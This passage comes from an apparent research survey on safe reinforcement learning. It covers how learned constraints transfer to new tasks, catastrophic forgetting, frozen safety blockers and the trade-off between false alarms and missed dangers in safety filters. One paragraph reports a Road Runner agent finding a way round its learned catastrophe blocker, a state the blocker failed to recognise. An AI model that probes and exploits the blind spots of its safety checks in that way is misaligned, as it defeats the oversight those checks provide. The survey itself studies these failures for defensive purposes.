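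Liu and Zhu prove that training brings the gradient of the objective within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of zero after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The constraint learned at that point may not be the true one. They also bound the error on any new task, and the bound is small if the task is close to the training tasks.

### When the new task is unlike the training tasks

Most of these guarantees, and Kim and colleagues' statistical guarantee for inferred constraints, assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour leave changes in this distribution to future work. How much of a guarantee still holds after such a change depends on what its proof relies on.

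An unusual task weakens Khattar and colleagues' guarantee the least, because the guarantee does not assume that tasks come from a distribution. Such a task only increases the divergence between the task's best policy and the starting policy. If the starting policy gives every action a probability of at least 1%, that divergence cannot exceed about 4.6, so with enough practice the agent still reaches a nearly compliant policy, though it may violate the constraint many times first.

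Xu and Zhu's guarantee holds in an unfamiliar task only if the starting policy is safe there. Each further step is then safe too, given correct advantages. If the starting policy is unsafe, the agent violates the constraint from its first episode, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will become safe.

Ni and Kamgarpour's method likewise depends on its fallback policy. At a noise level of 0.7 in their grid, a policy computed for 0.5 might enter unsafe cells too often. The agent would eventually drop one candidate after another, because the observed costs would not match the recorded ones. An empty candidate list would warn that the task is unfamiliar, but the algorithm has no rule for that case, and the violations would already have happened. If the fallback policy keeps its margin in the unfamiliar task, the agent seems to stay safe, because it gives a candidate more weight only after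 that candidate's costs have matched. However, it would lose the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

Exact Bayesian inference can become confident in the wrong task, because Bayes' rule never gives a positive probability to a task whose prior probability is zero. Suppose the car needs 30 m to stop, but the prior allows only for 10 m or 20 m. If the measurements are noisy, the belief settles on 20 m, the closer value. A filter that uses this belief starts braking 20 m from the wall, and the car hits it at about 5.8 m/s.

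Experiments outside the training range are more encouraging than the theory, but there are few of them. Cho and Sun's agent coped with more hazards and a lower cost limit than in training. Luo and colleagues trained on pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8 and tested on a length of 1, where MESA did about as well as the alternatives. They also trained on HalfCheetah with joints that had no power and tested on joints that kept 50% to 95% of it. MESA had far fewer violations there than the critic without an outer loop. However, a weakened joint is arguably an easier case than a dead one, since it lies between the failures in the training data and a healthy robot.

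Some newer work relaxes the assumption that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) treats the sequence of tasks as a Markov process, in which the next task depends on the current one, and learns to choose starting parameters for the next task. Moeini, Kwon and Bozkurt (2025), in *Safe In-context Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to adapt safely to tasks outside the training distribution using only their interaction history, without changing any weights.

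Training on a wider range of tasks is the obvious remedy, but methods that need one policy to be safe on every task then have to start more cautiously. If the training set also includes a floor that requires 80 cm of clearance, the robot has to start at 80 cm in every room, and it needs 14 updates instead of six to reach the right clearance on carpet. In a room with only 70 cm of space beside the vase, it could not get past until it had adapted.

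## Keeping constraints through a sequence of tasks

An agent that moves through a sequence of tasks has to remember what it has learned about safety as well as apply it to the next task. Continued training can erase that knowledge, because a neural network uses the same weights in many situations and an update that improves its behaviour in one can change its behaviour in others. Researchers call this loss of learned behaviour catastrophic forgetting.

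Agents forget how to avoid hazards especially easily because failures disappear from their training data as they get safer. A safety critic can lose its ability to recognise failures for the same reason. Suppose a robot has learned to steer around a vase reliably. Each further update improves its driving elsewhere in the room but also slightly changes what it would do near the vase, and no data correct that change. After enough updates, the robot may try the straight path again, break a vase and have to relearn the detour.

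### Forgetting in Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, observed this in the video game Pong, where the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. They made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone, and for about four hours a person blocked every move into it. After that, the only safeguard for one agent was a penalty for entering the zone, which was larger than anything it could win in a game. The agent rarely entered the zone but never stopped doing so completely.

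To find the cause, the researchers counted how often an agent attempted forbidden moves while a safeguard kept blocking and penalising those moves. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose its actions with some randomness. The table gives attempts per episode.

| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

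Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued, so the updates were the main problem. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between about one in a billion and 0.3.

The task never changed in this experiment. The penalty was also large enough that entering the zone was never worthwhile, but an agent learns from a penalty only when it incurs one.

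### A definition that includes earlier tasks

Coursey and colleagues define safe continual reinforcement learning as a constrained problem that also covers the tasks already learned. While the agent is learning task $\tau$, it should find

$$\max_\pi J_r^{(\tau)}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
J_r^{(j)}(\pi)\ge J_r^{(j)}(\pi_j^*)-\epsilon & \text{for every earlier task } j,\\
J_c^{(j)}(\pi)\le d^{(j)} & \text{for every earlier task } j \text{ and for } \tau.
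\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_j^*$ is the best policy the agent found when it learned task $j$. The first condition lets the reward on an old task fall by at most $\epsilon$. The second requires the policy to meet the cost limit of every task so far. The original states both conditions for every starting state. For example, a robot that has learned to reach the window must still reach the door almost as well as before, and it must stay within the broken-vase limit on both routes.

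Their experiments cover a narrower case. The constraints are soft, the changes between tasks are abrupt, and the agent knows when they happen.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is a common way to reduce forgetting. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered in an earlier task:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,\qquad
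F_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi_{\theta^*}(a_n\mid s_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

At the end of a task, the program saves the weights $\theta^*$ and records $N$ steps of the finished policy. The importance $F_i$ measures how strongly the probabilities of the recorded actions respond to weight $i$. In the next task, the program adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $L_{\text{new}}$ for moving weights away from their saved values, especially important weights. With a strength $\kappa$ of 10, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 5 to the loss if its importance is 4, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.01. The program adds another such penalty after every task.

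The choice of recorded steps affects safety. Coursey and colleagues use steps from the last episode of each task, when the agent should already be avoiding the hazard. If the robot never comes near the vase in that episode, weights that matter only near the vase are assigned low importance, and later training can change them freely.

Standard EWC also doesn't account for cost. Safe EWC does so by training the agent on the reward $r-\beta c$, with $\beta=5$ in the experiments. This is a fixed penalty with no cost limit. The agent learns to avoid cost in each task, and EWC then protects the weights that produce that behaviour.

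Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward alone and changes the importance instead:

$$F_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{1}{1+c_n}\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi_{\theta^*}(a_n\mid s_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

Steps with a high cost $c_n$ count less, so the weights that produce unsafe actions can change more freely than those that produce safe ones. But the agent still has no incentive to avoid cost. The reweighting is also mild when the cost is either 0 or 1, because an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one.

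### A cheetah, an ant and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues tested these methods on three simulated benchmarks. In the first, HalfCheetah earns reward for running but incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds 3.2 m/s. Over eight stages, it loses its front or back leg and gets it back. The second has the same setup with Ant, which loses two legs at a time and has a speed limit of 2.6 m/s. In the third, a robot arm has to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three tasks. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

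Each cell in the table gives the final reward (for the arm, the success rate), the forgetting and the total cost during training. Forgetting is the loss of performance between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit, as a fraction of what the agent had gained by learning. CPPO-PID is a Lagrangian version of PPO that adjusts its multiplier with a feedback controller.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Ant | Arm and mug |
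|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 0.24 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 0.02 / 9,181 | 89% / 0.44 / 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 / 0.24 / 6,423 | 3,645 / 0.01 / 11,062 | 88% / 0.37 / 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 0.59 / 496 | 2,709 / 0.30 / 886 | 85% / 0.56 / 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 / 0.28 / 831 | 2,676 / 0.00 / 1,010 | 12% / 0.03 / 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 / 0.24 / 577 | 2,689 / 0.01 / 801 | 1% / −0.62 / 18,057 |
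| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.18 / 393 | 2,690 / 0.05 / 312 | 14% / 0.07 / 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 / 0.22 / 6,294 | 3,740 / 0.01 / 11,209 | 79% / 0.51 / 126,259 |

Safe EWC did best on HalfCheetah, where it had the lowest cost and the least forgetting in the table. Cost-Fisher EWC behaved much like PPO with ordinary EWC and was about as unsafe. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting an agent forget the weights behind unsafe behaviour is not enough to make it safe.

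A low forgetting score can mean that an algorithm had learned little to begin with. On Ant, most algorithms learned the task well only near the end of the sequence, so they had little to forget earlier. Safe EWC also had little to forget on the arm, where it succeeded 14% of the time. The costs on the arm also varied widely, with a standard deviation above the average for every algorithm except Safe EWC.

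It is also unclear how much EWC contributed to the low costs. The study did not test PPO with the same cost penalty but without EWC, so the penalty alone may explain most of the improvement. One ablation moved the penalty from the reward to the loss. Its results match those of PPO with EWC in every reported digit, as if the penalty had no effect. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak. A simpler explanation would be that the program added the recorded cost as a constant, which has no gradient and cannot affect training.

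*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, an earlier paper by the same group (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), compared three of these algorithms. When the intact HalfCheetah returned, CPO had lost 47% of its earlier reward, PPO with EWC 26% and Safe EWC 20%. With the front leg missing, CPO lost 108%, so its reward fell below zero, while PPO with EWC lost 31%. CPO, the constrained method, therefore forgot more than PPO with EWC, the continual-learning method, in both of these cases, but it forgot slightly less with the back leg missing (68% against 72%). However, PPO with EWC did not enforce the speed limit, and its total cost on the intact robot was about 25,000, compared with 787 for CPO and 680 for Safe EWC. The study used missing legs because milder changes, such as a different mass or friction, let one policy handle every task.

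### More cost after a task change

The arm experiment also shows that a new task can raise cost even when the safety requirement stays the same. When the task changed from closing the faucet to pushing the button, the arm trained with CPO tilted the mug much more for a while, although the mug and the cost function had not changed. The same thing happened when the button task was repeated.

Coursey and colleagues interpret this as the agent forgetting the constraint. The first spike could have another cause, since the button task may take the arm past the mug along a path it has never practised. The second spike is better evidence of forgetting, because CPO had already trained on the button task for two million steps by then. Safe EWC had no such spikes, but its arm rarely completed its task, so it may also have rarely come close to the mug.

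### A boundary instead of a penalty

A strong enough reward can outweigh EWC's penalty. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with a fixed range for each weight. The method starts with a safe policy and a list of all states in which some action is unsafe. It then searches for the largest ranges around the current weights within which every policy provably prefers a safe action in all those states. If an update during later training takes a weight out of its range, the method moves the weight back to the nearest end of the range.

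They tested this on a small Frozen Lake grid, moving the agent to a second lake with holes in different places. All methods learned the second lake perfectly. Back on the first lake, the results differed:

| Training on the second lake | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Episodes without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

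Forgetting the safe choice in a few states did so much damage because one wrong choice on the usual route is enough to ruin most episodes. In a second grid world, the agent collects apples and has to avoid poisoned ones. Agents trained with ordinary PPO and with EWC had forgotten the safe choice in 7% of dangerous states there, but every test episode was safe because they never reached those states. Testing only by running the policy can therefore miss forgetting that would show up from a different starting position.

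The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into holes while it learns the new one. The method also needs a complete list of dangerous states, which limits it to small, discrete worlds. A good policy for the new task may not exist within the ranges.

### Training on all tasks at once

If the designer has data from every task, the agent can learn all the tasks together. Each update then includes data from the old tasks, so the agent's behaviour on them keeps being corrected. *CDCP* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on recorded data from nine simulated driving tasks, with three levels of difficulty and three traffic densities. The policy is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a sequence of actions that fits a requested reward and cost.

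Joint training avoids forgetting but introduces interference, in which updates for different tasks change the same weights in different directions. Guan and colleagues counter this by rebalancing the tasks during training, so that no task dominates and tasks that improve slowly get larger updates.

With a cost limit of 25 per task, the researchers' policy had an average reward of 270 and an average cost of 23. It exceeded the limit on only one task, where its cost was 25.2. An older method that they had adapted to several tasks had an average cost of 22, but it met the limit on average only because low costs on the other tasks offset costs between 31 and 37 on the three easiest.

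In another test, Guan and colleagues trained a policy on six tasks and held out the three with dense traffic. Given a few example drives, the policy met the limit on two of the held-out tasks and came close on the third. The held-out tasks differed from the training tasks mainly in the number of cars.

Joint training protects behaviour in the tasks whose data the designer keeps. An agent that learns its tasks one at a time can approximate joint training by storing old experience and mixing it into later updates. Coursey and colleagues tried this with PPO. On HalfCheetah, it had the lowest forgetting of any method they tested, 0.17, but its reward was only 505. On the other two benchmarks, the program ran out of memory.

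### Policies that take the limit as an input

Sometimes only the cost limit changes between tasks. For example, a designer may allow a car more risk on an empty road than in a crowded street. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a single policy $\pi(a\mid s,d)$ that receives the limit $d$ along with the state, so the designer can change the limit without retraining.

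Simply adding the limit to the agent's observations did not work well. Yao and colleagues collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested 13 limits from 10 to 70. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, two algorithms with this simple change exceeded the limit by 13 and 20 on average. Yao and colleagues' method exceeded it by 0.3. It estimates reward and cost as

$$Q(s,a\mid d)=\psi(s,a)^\top z(d),$$

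where $\psi$ describes the action in its state and $z$ describes the effect of the limit. This lets it estimate values for limits it has never practised. It then calculates a good policy for each of many limits and trains the network to imitate them all. On one of the five tasks, blending separately trained policies was safer, with an average excess of 0.2 against 3.1.

Guan and colleagues' policy, trained for a cost limit of 25, can also be given other limits. Its average cost was 19.9 at a limit of 20 and 29.3 at a limit of 30. At a limit of zero, its average cost fell to 1.3, which still did not meet the hard constraint. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a planner that met changing limits on 36 of 38 tasks. It criticises policies that choose one action at a time because small errors at each step can add up to a large error in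 total cost.

This approach handles changes in how much cost is acceptable, but not changes in the cost function. Further training can also overwrite a conditioned policy, as it can any other policy. Moeini and colleagues avoid this by keeping all weights fixed during adaptation. But according to *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such an agent can still choose actions that would exceed its remaining budget, so a separate module with fixed weights should check each action.

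### A separate module that stays fixed

A safety module with its own frozen weights, such as the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, retains the constraints it has learned even when the policy changes. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends this idea to soft constraints. Its method estimates in advance how much cost budget the agent needs to finish safely from each state, independently of the policy being trained, and rules out actions that would leave too little budget.

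Saunders and colleagues used a module of this kind as their safeguard in Pong. They trained a classifier, called the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and then used it to replace the person for the rest of training. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and in Space Invaders, where the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Pong, the same blocker worked perfectly on agents with other architectures and learning algorithms, including one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

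The blocker only partly succeeded in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Agents can score more points in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating the level. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position the blocker apparently did not recognise as dangerous. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the training labels, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. Freezing a module prevents forgetting, but an agent that keeps learning has unlimited time to find the module's errors.

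Training the blocker is also harder if the agent already avoids catastrophes. In Pong, one in 166 observations was an attempted catastrophe, so the person needed about four hours to label 120 of them. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and labeling 120 would have taken 110 days.

Anisimov and colleagues point out that a module of this kind can hide forgetting in the policy. If the policy has forgotten the forbidden zone, the agent looks safe until someone removes the blocker or the blocker misses an unsafe action.

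A frozen module can also go out of date. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, simulated a car merging onto a motorway while the traffic density, the other drivers' aggressiveness and the sensor noise changed. An agent without constraints averaged 165 violations, compared with 4.8 for an agent with fixed constraints and 1.6 for one that adapted its constraints to current and predicted conditions. For example, the adaptive agent kept larger gaps when it expected dense traffic. It earned about 8% less reward than the agent with fixed constraints. It also read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them and could adapt its constraints wrongly if it inferred them incorrectly.

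## False alarms and missed dangers in new surroundings

Learned safety knowledge can fail when the next room looks different, even if the task, the motors and the safety requirement stay the same. Suppose every vase in the source task was blue. A constraint against touching blue objects then fits the robot's experience as well as one against touching fragile objects. In the new room, it keeps the robot away from a blue cushion, which is a false alarm, and lets it drive into a clear glass lamp, which is a missed danger. (The non-existent maze walls, the stopping distance inherited from a car with weak brakes and the cube grips that the critic rejected were also false alarms.) Making this constraint stricter or looser reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, the robot has to learn a better feature than colour.

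### Learning the wrong feature

The clearest evidence of this mistake comes from research on learned goals. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were trained on such levels and then tested on levels with the coin in a random place. They still ran competently to the end but often missed the coin. During training, the coin had always been at the end, so the reward did not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end.

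Learning from demonstrations carries the same risk. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, point out that a learned reward can pick up accidental correlations when demonstrations are scarce and come from different sources. They add a term to the training objective to favour relationships that hold across the sources. Their agents did better in transfer tests, though the tests involved learned rewards rather than constraints.

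A designer can also test for the mistake. *ReCCoVER* (2022) presents a method that changes the environment to break a suspected correlation, then compares the agent with a policy that ignores some of the features. If the agent fails and the other policy succeeds, the agent was probably relying on a feature it should have ignored. For the robot, a designer could repaint the vases and check whether a policy that ignores colour avoids them better.

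### How often an alarm is false

Suppose a detector blocks 95% of hazardous actions and 2% of safe ones. The share of its blocks that are mistaken depends on how common hazards are. The table compares two rooms in which the robot proposes 10,000 actions.

| | 10 hazardous actions | 500 hazardous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions blocked | 9.5 | 475 |
| Hazardous actions missed | 0.5 | 25 |
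| Safe actions blocked | about 200 | 190 |
| All blocks | about 209 | 665 |
| Share of blocks that are mistaken | 95% | 29% |

In the first room, someone who reviews the detector's blocks finds about twenty mistaken ones for every correct one and may conclude that the detector is too strict. In the second room, most blocks are correct, but the detector misses 25 dangers. Loosening it because of experience in the first room would make it miss more in the second.

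This calculation keeps the two error rates fixed. Unfamiliar surroundings can also change the rates themselves, as the cushion and the lamp do.

### Known dangers in unseen layouts

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents avoid a familiar danger in a new layout. The first environments were 5-by-5 grids with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and the episode ended without reward after 50 steps. In the harder version, the agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it and uncovered the map as it moved. It had one episode in each test grid, with no further learning.

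Agents using DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still entered the lava in some test grids after training on 1,000 others. Kenton and colleagues tried two changes. First, they averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks (an ensemble) to reduce the effect of any single network's mistake. Second, they trained a catastrophe classifier on the agent's recorded actions. If the classifier rejected the agent's preferred action, the program tried the next best. If it rejected every action, the program ended the episode.

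Both changes reduced catastrophes significantly. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier solved fewer test grids than plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the classifier raised too many false alarms, which ended some episodes early.

They then used a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. They trained five PPO agents on each training set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and combined the five by voting or averaging. The combined agents had about as many catastrophes as a single agent, though slightly fewer after training on 10 levels. Combining probably helped little because the mistake comes longer before the catastrophe than in the grid, where a single step leads into the lava. In CoinRun, the agent enters the backward reachable tube when it jumps, because it cannot change course in mid-air and lands in the lava several steps later.

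The ensemble was more useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues predicted catastrophes from

$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five agents' value estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With 10 training levels, including the disagreement $\sigma$ improved predictions of a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and after training on more levels. This limits its use for calling a person, because one step before the landing the agent is already in the air.

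An agent may also fail to notice that anything is unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Being able to ask consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. That state apparently did not represent the coin, so they could not use it to detect that the coin was in a new place.

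### From walls to poles and people

Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, changed the type of obstacle between tasks. Their simulated robots earned reward for moving along a cluttered hallway and incurred a cost for touching obstacles, which they detected with a 50-by-50-pixel depth camera. The obstacles were walls in varying positions in the source task and poles or moving human figures in the target tasks.

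The Point robot controlled its speed and heading directly, while the four-legged Doggo had to learn to walk. Both learned with a Lagrangian algorithm and a cost limit of 0.01 per step, or 10 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The table compares agents trained from scratch in the target task with transferred agents before any further training.

| Robot and obstacles | From scratch: reward / cost | Transferred: reward / cost |
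|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,090 / 0.4 | 756 / 1,000 |
| Point, people | 1,040 / 16 | 935 / 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 / 1.8 | 877 / 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 / 2.2 | 946 / 3.9 |

Three of the four transfers stayed within the limit. The fourth failed badly, with a cost of 1,000, which suggests that the robot was touching a pole at almost every step. Knight and Achiam mention that a transferred agent can get stuck between poles because it has never seen round objects. The cost does not show whether Point failed to recognise the poles or recognised them but could not get free.

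The results with people look safer partly because of how the researchers counted contact. A human figure could fall on top of a robot, so they counted only the first contact between the robot and each figure. A robot that leaned against one figure for a whole episode would have a cost of 1.

When trained further on the target tasks, the transferred Doggo agents accumulated much less total cost than agents trained from scratch. Knight and Achiam attribute this mostly to the similarity of the environments. The agents also received their last reward and cost as inputs, and learned to step back after a collision. Stepping back limits the damage from a missed danger but doesn't prevent the first collision.

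### More varied training

If an agent relies on the wrong feature, the obvious remedy is to train it where that feature is misleading. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents missed the coin less often when it was placed randomly in more of their training levels. The coin's position need not vary much, as *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere.

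Variety in training helps only if it includes the feature that causes the error. Knight and Achiam varied the positions of the walls but not their shape, and the shape changed in the target tasks. Similarly, moving blue vases around the room would not teach the robot to ignore colour. Even a large number of environments may not be enough, since DQN still had failures after training on 1,000 grids. Kenton and colleagues note that earlier work on similar grids achieved perfect generalisation with 10,000 environments, but designers of real robots rarely have that many.

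### Asking for confidence in a constraint

When more data are not available, the designer can make the constraint stricter to allow for the uncertainty. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose how confident to be that an inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. Their method describes the safety of a path $\tau$ by a number $\phi(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of people who would call the path safe. The demonstrations give a probability distribution over this number. For a confidence level $\lambda$, the method uses the highest value $\phi^*$ that satisfies

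$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)\ge\lambda.$$

The distribution is a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of evidence for and against safety. If nine demonstrations support a path and none count against it, the average estimate of $\phi$ is 0.91, but at 90% confidence the method uses 0.79. With 99 supporting demonstrations it uses 0.98, so more evidence loosens the constraint. A path that resembles no demonstration gets 0.10 and would probably be off limits.

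In an experiment with a simulated walking robot and 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With the confidence level fixed at 80%, reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 300, and violations eventually fell below 20% in each case. The user can therefore tell whether a low reward means more demonstrations are needed.

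A neural network estimates the counts by comparing a new path with the demonstrated ones. If the comparison is based on colour, a path through the glass lamp could resemble many safe demonstrations, and the method would assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Subramanian and colleagues tested each constraint in the environment it came from, so the results do not show how reliable the confidence levels are elsewhere.

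### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Some recent safety filters block actions whose consequences they cannot predict reliably. They use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change those numbers. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows why the reliability of these predictions needs a separate check. In a simulated driving task, the world model had no data on the car entering a forbidden zone. For actions that would take the car into that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

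Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement $u$. It then replaces the usual safety margin $\ell(z)$ of a latent state $z$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The filter uses it to compute a safety value function, so it also avoids states from which the robot could no longer get back to familiar ones.

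Seo and colleagues set the threshold so that few steps in recordings of familiar situations exceed it, which limits false alarms in familiar surroundings. There is no matching guarantee for missed dangers, because unfamiliar examples are by definition not available for calibration. In a test with a simulated car, where the training data contained no failures, the choice of threshold mattered a great deal.

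| Threshold | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 4% | 15% |
| Calibrated value | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 57% | 2% |

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filters differed in what they treated as unsafe:

| Treated as unsafe | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
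|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder measure does not distinguish a lack of data from ordinary randomness, so it blocks more actions. It produced slightly fewer failures than the better measure, but fewer successes than using no filter.

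How much the filter hinders the task also depends on the policy it filters. With a policy that imitated recorded examples, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15%, but successes rose only from 52% to 57%. Most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts, which rose from 4% to 28%. Seo and colleagues propose that the robot stop and ask for a person if even the filter's backup action leads somewhere unfamiliar.

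The rule can also miss unfamiliar conditions. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks had all learned from the same data and made the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes next. Their filter judges an action by the worst latent state within a certain distance of the predicted one, and this distance grows after large prediction errors. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Their filter had the highest success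 rate, but it reacts only to past errors, so it cannot anticipate a danger that gives no earlier sign.

### Reporting both errors

An evaluation has to report unfinished tasks as well as failures, because a robot that never moves has a failure rate of zero. Kenton and colleagues and Seo and colleagues report both. Lindner and colleagues similarly plot how often their method falls back on a default safe policy, separately from constraint violations.

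Replaying recorded behaviour makes false alarms and missed dangers easier to separate. Cao and Bansal recorded a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions. They replayed the throws with each filter and counted how many failures it prevented and how many successes it preserved. A filter that always stopped the arm would prevent every failure but preserve no successes.

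Another approach is to hold one error rate constant and compare the other. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested three filters for a ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. They used each filter's scores on known hazards held out of training to set its threshold, so that it would miss about 2% of such hazards.

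| How the filter learned about safety | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to a finished world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Safety labels included in the world model's training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate image network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The filters look equally good in the first column, but the second shows that a filter with an acceptable overall rate can still often miss one kind of hazard. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same push hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter never distinguished the two scenes because the world model had not kept the block's position, although the block was visible in the images. The third filter classified both scenes correctly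 in 86% of pairs.

Stricter thresholds made all three filters refuse many more safe actions. Lowering the permitted miss rate from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 28% for the third filter and from 30% to 67% for the first. The permitted rate applies only to hazards like those used to set the threshold, so it may not hold in a new maze.

An evaluation should also include the share of actions that were hazardous. In this maze, 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazardous, so about 45% of the third filter's refusals would be mistaken. If only 10 in 10,000 actions were hazardous, the filter would refuse about 1,600 safe actions at the same error rates, and more than 99% of its refusals would be mistaken.

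## Why safe behaviour can be harder to generalise than task performance

In a May 2026 study, researchers trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents copied both about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher much less accurately. This result is compatible with Ray and colleagues' conjecture that constraints transfer better than rewards, because a rule can stay the same while the behaviour that satisfies it changes a great deal from task to task.

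### How sharply the right behaviour changes

Suppose a robot starts 2 m from the centre of a vase, must stay at least 40 cm from that centre, and has a goal 2 m beyond it. The goal then moves 1 cm, from just left of the line through the vase to just right of it. A robot that ignores the vase changes its heading by about 0.14 degrees. A robot that takes the shortest safe route switches to the other side of the vase, so its initial heading changes by about 23 degrees. If the robot ignores the vase, a learner can estimate the heading for a new goal by averaging the headings for the goals on either side, but if the robot must avoid the vase, averaging a left detour and a right detour gives a heading straight into it.

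The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. If $K(\theta)$ is the right behaviour for task $\theta$, it is the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert K(\theta_1)-K(\theta_2)\rVert}{\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert}$$

over all pairs of tasks. The careless robot's constant is about 14 degrees per metre. The careful robot's is at least 2,300, and it has no upper limit because the two goals could be even closer together.

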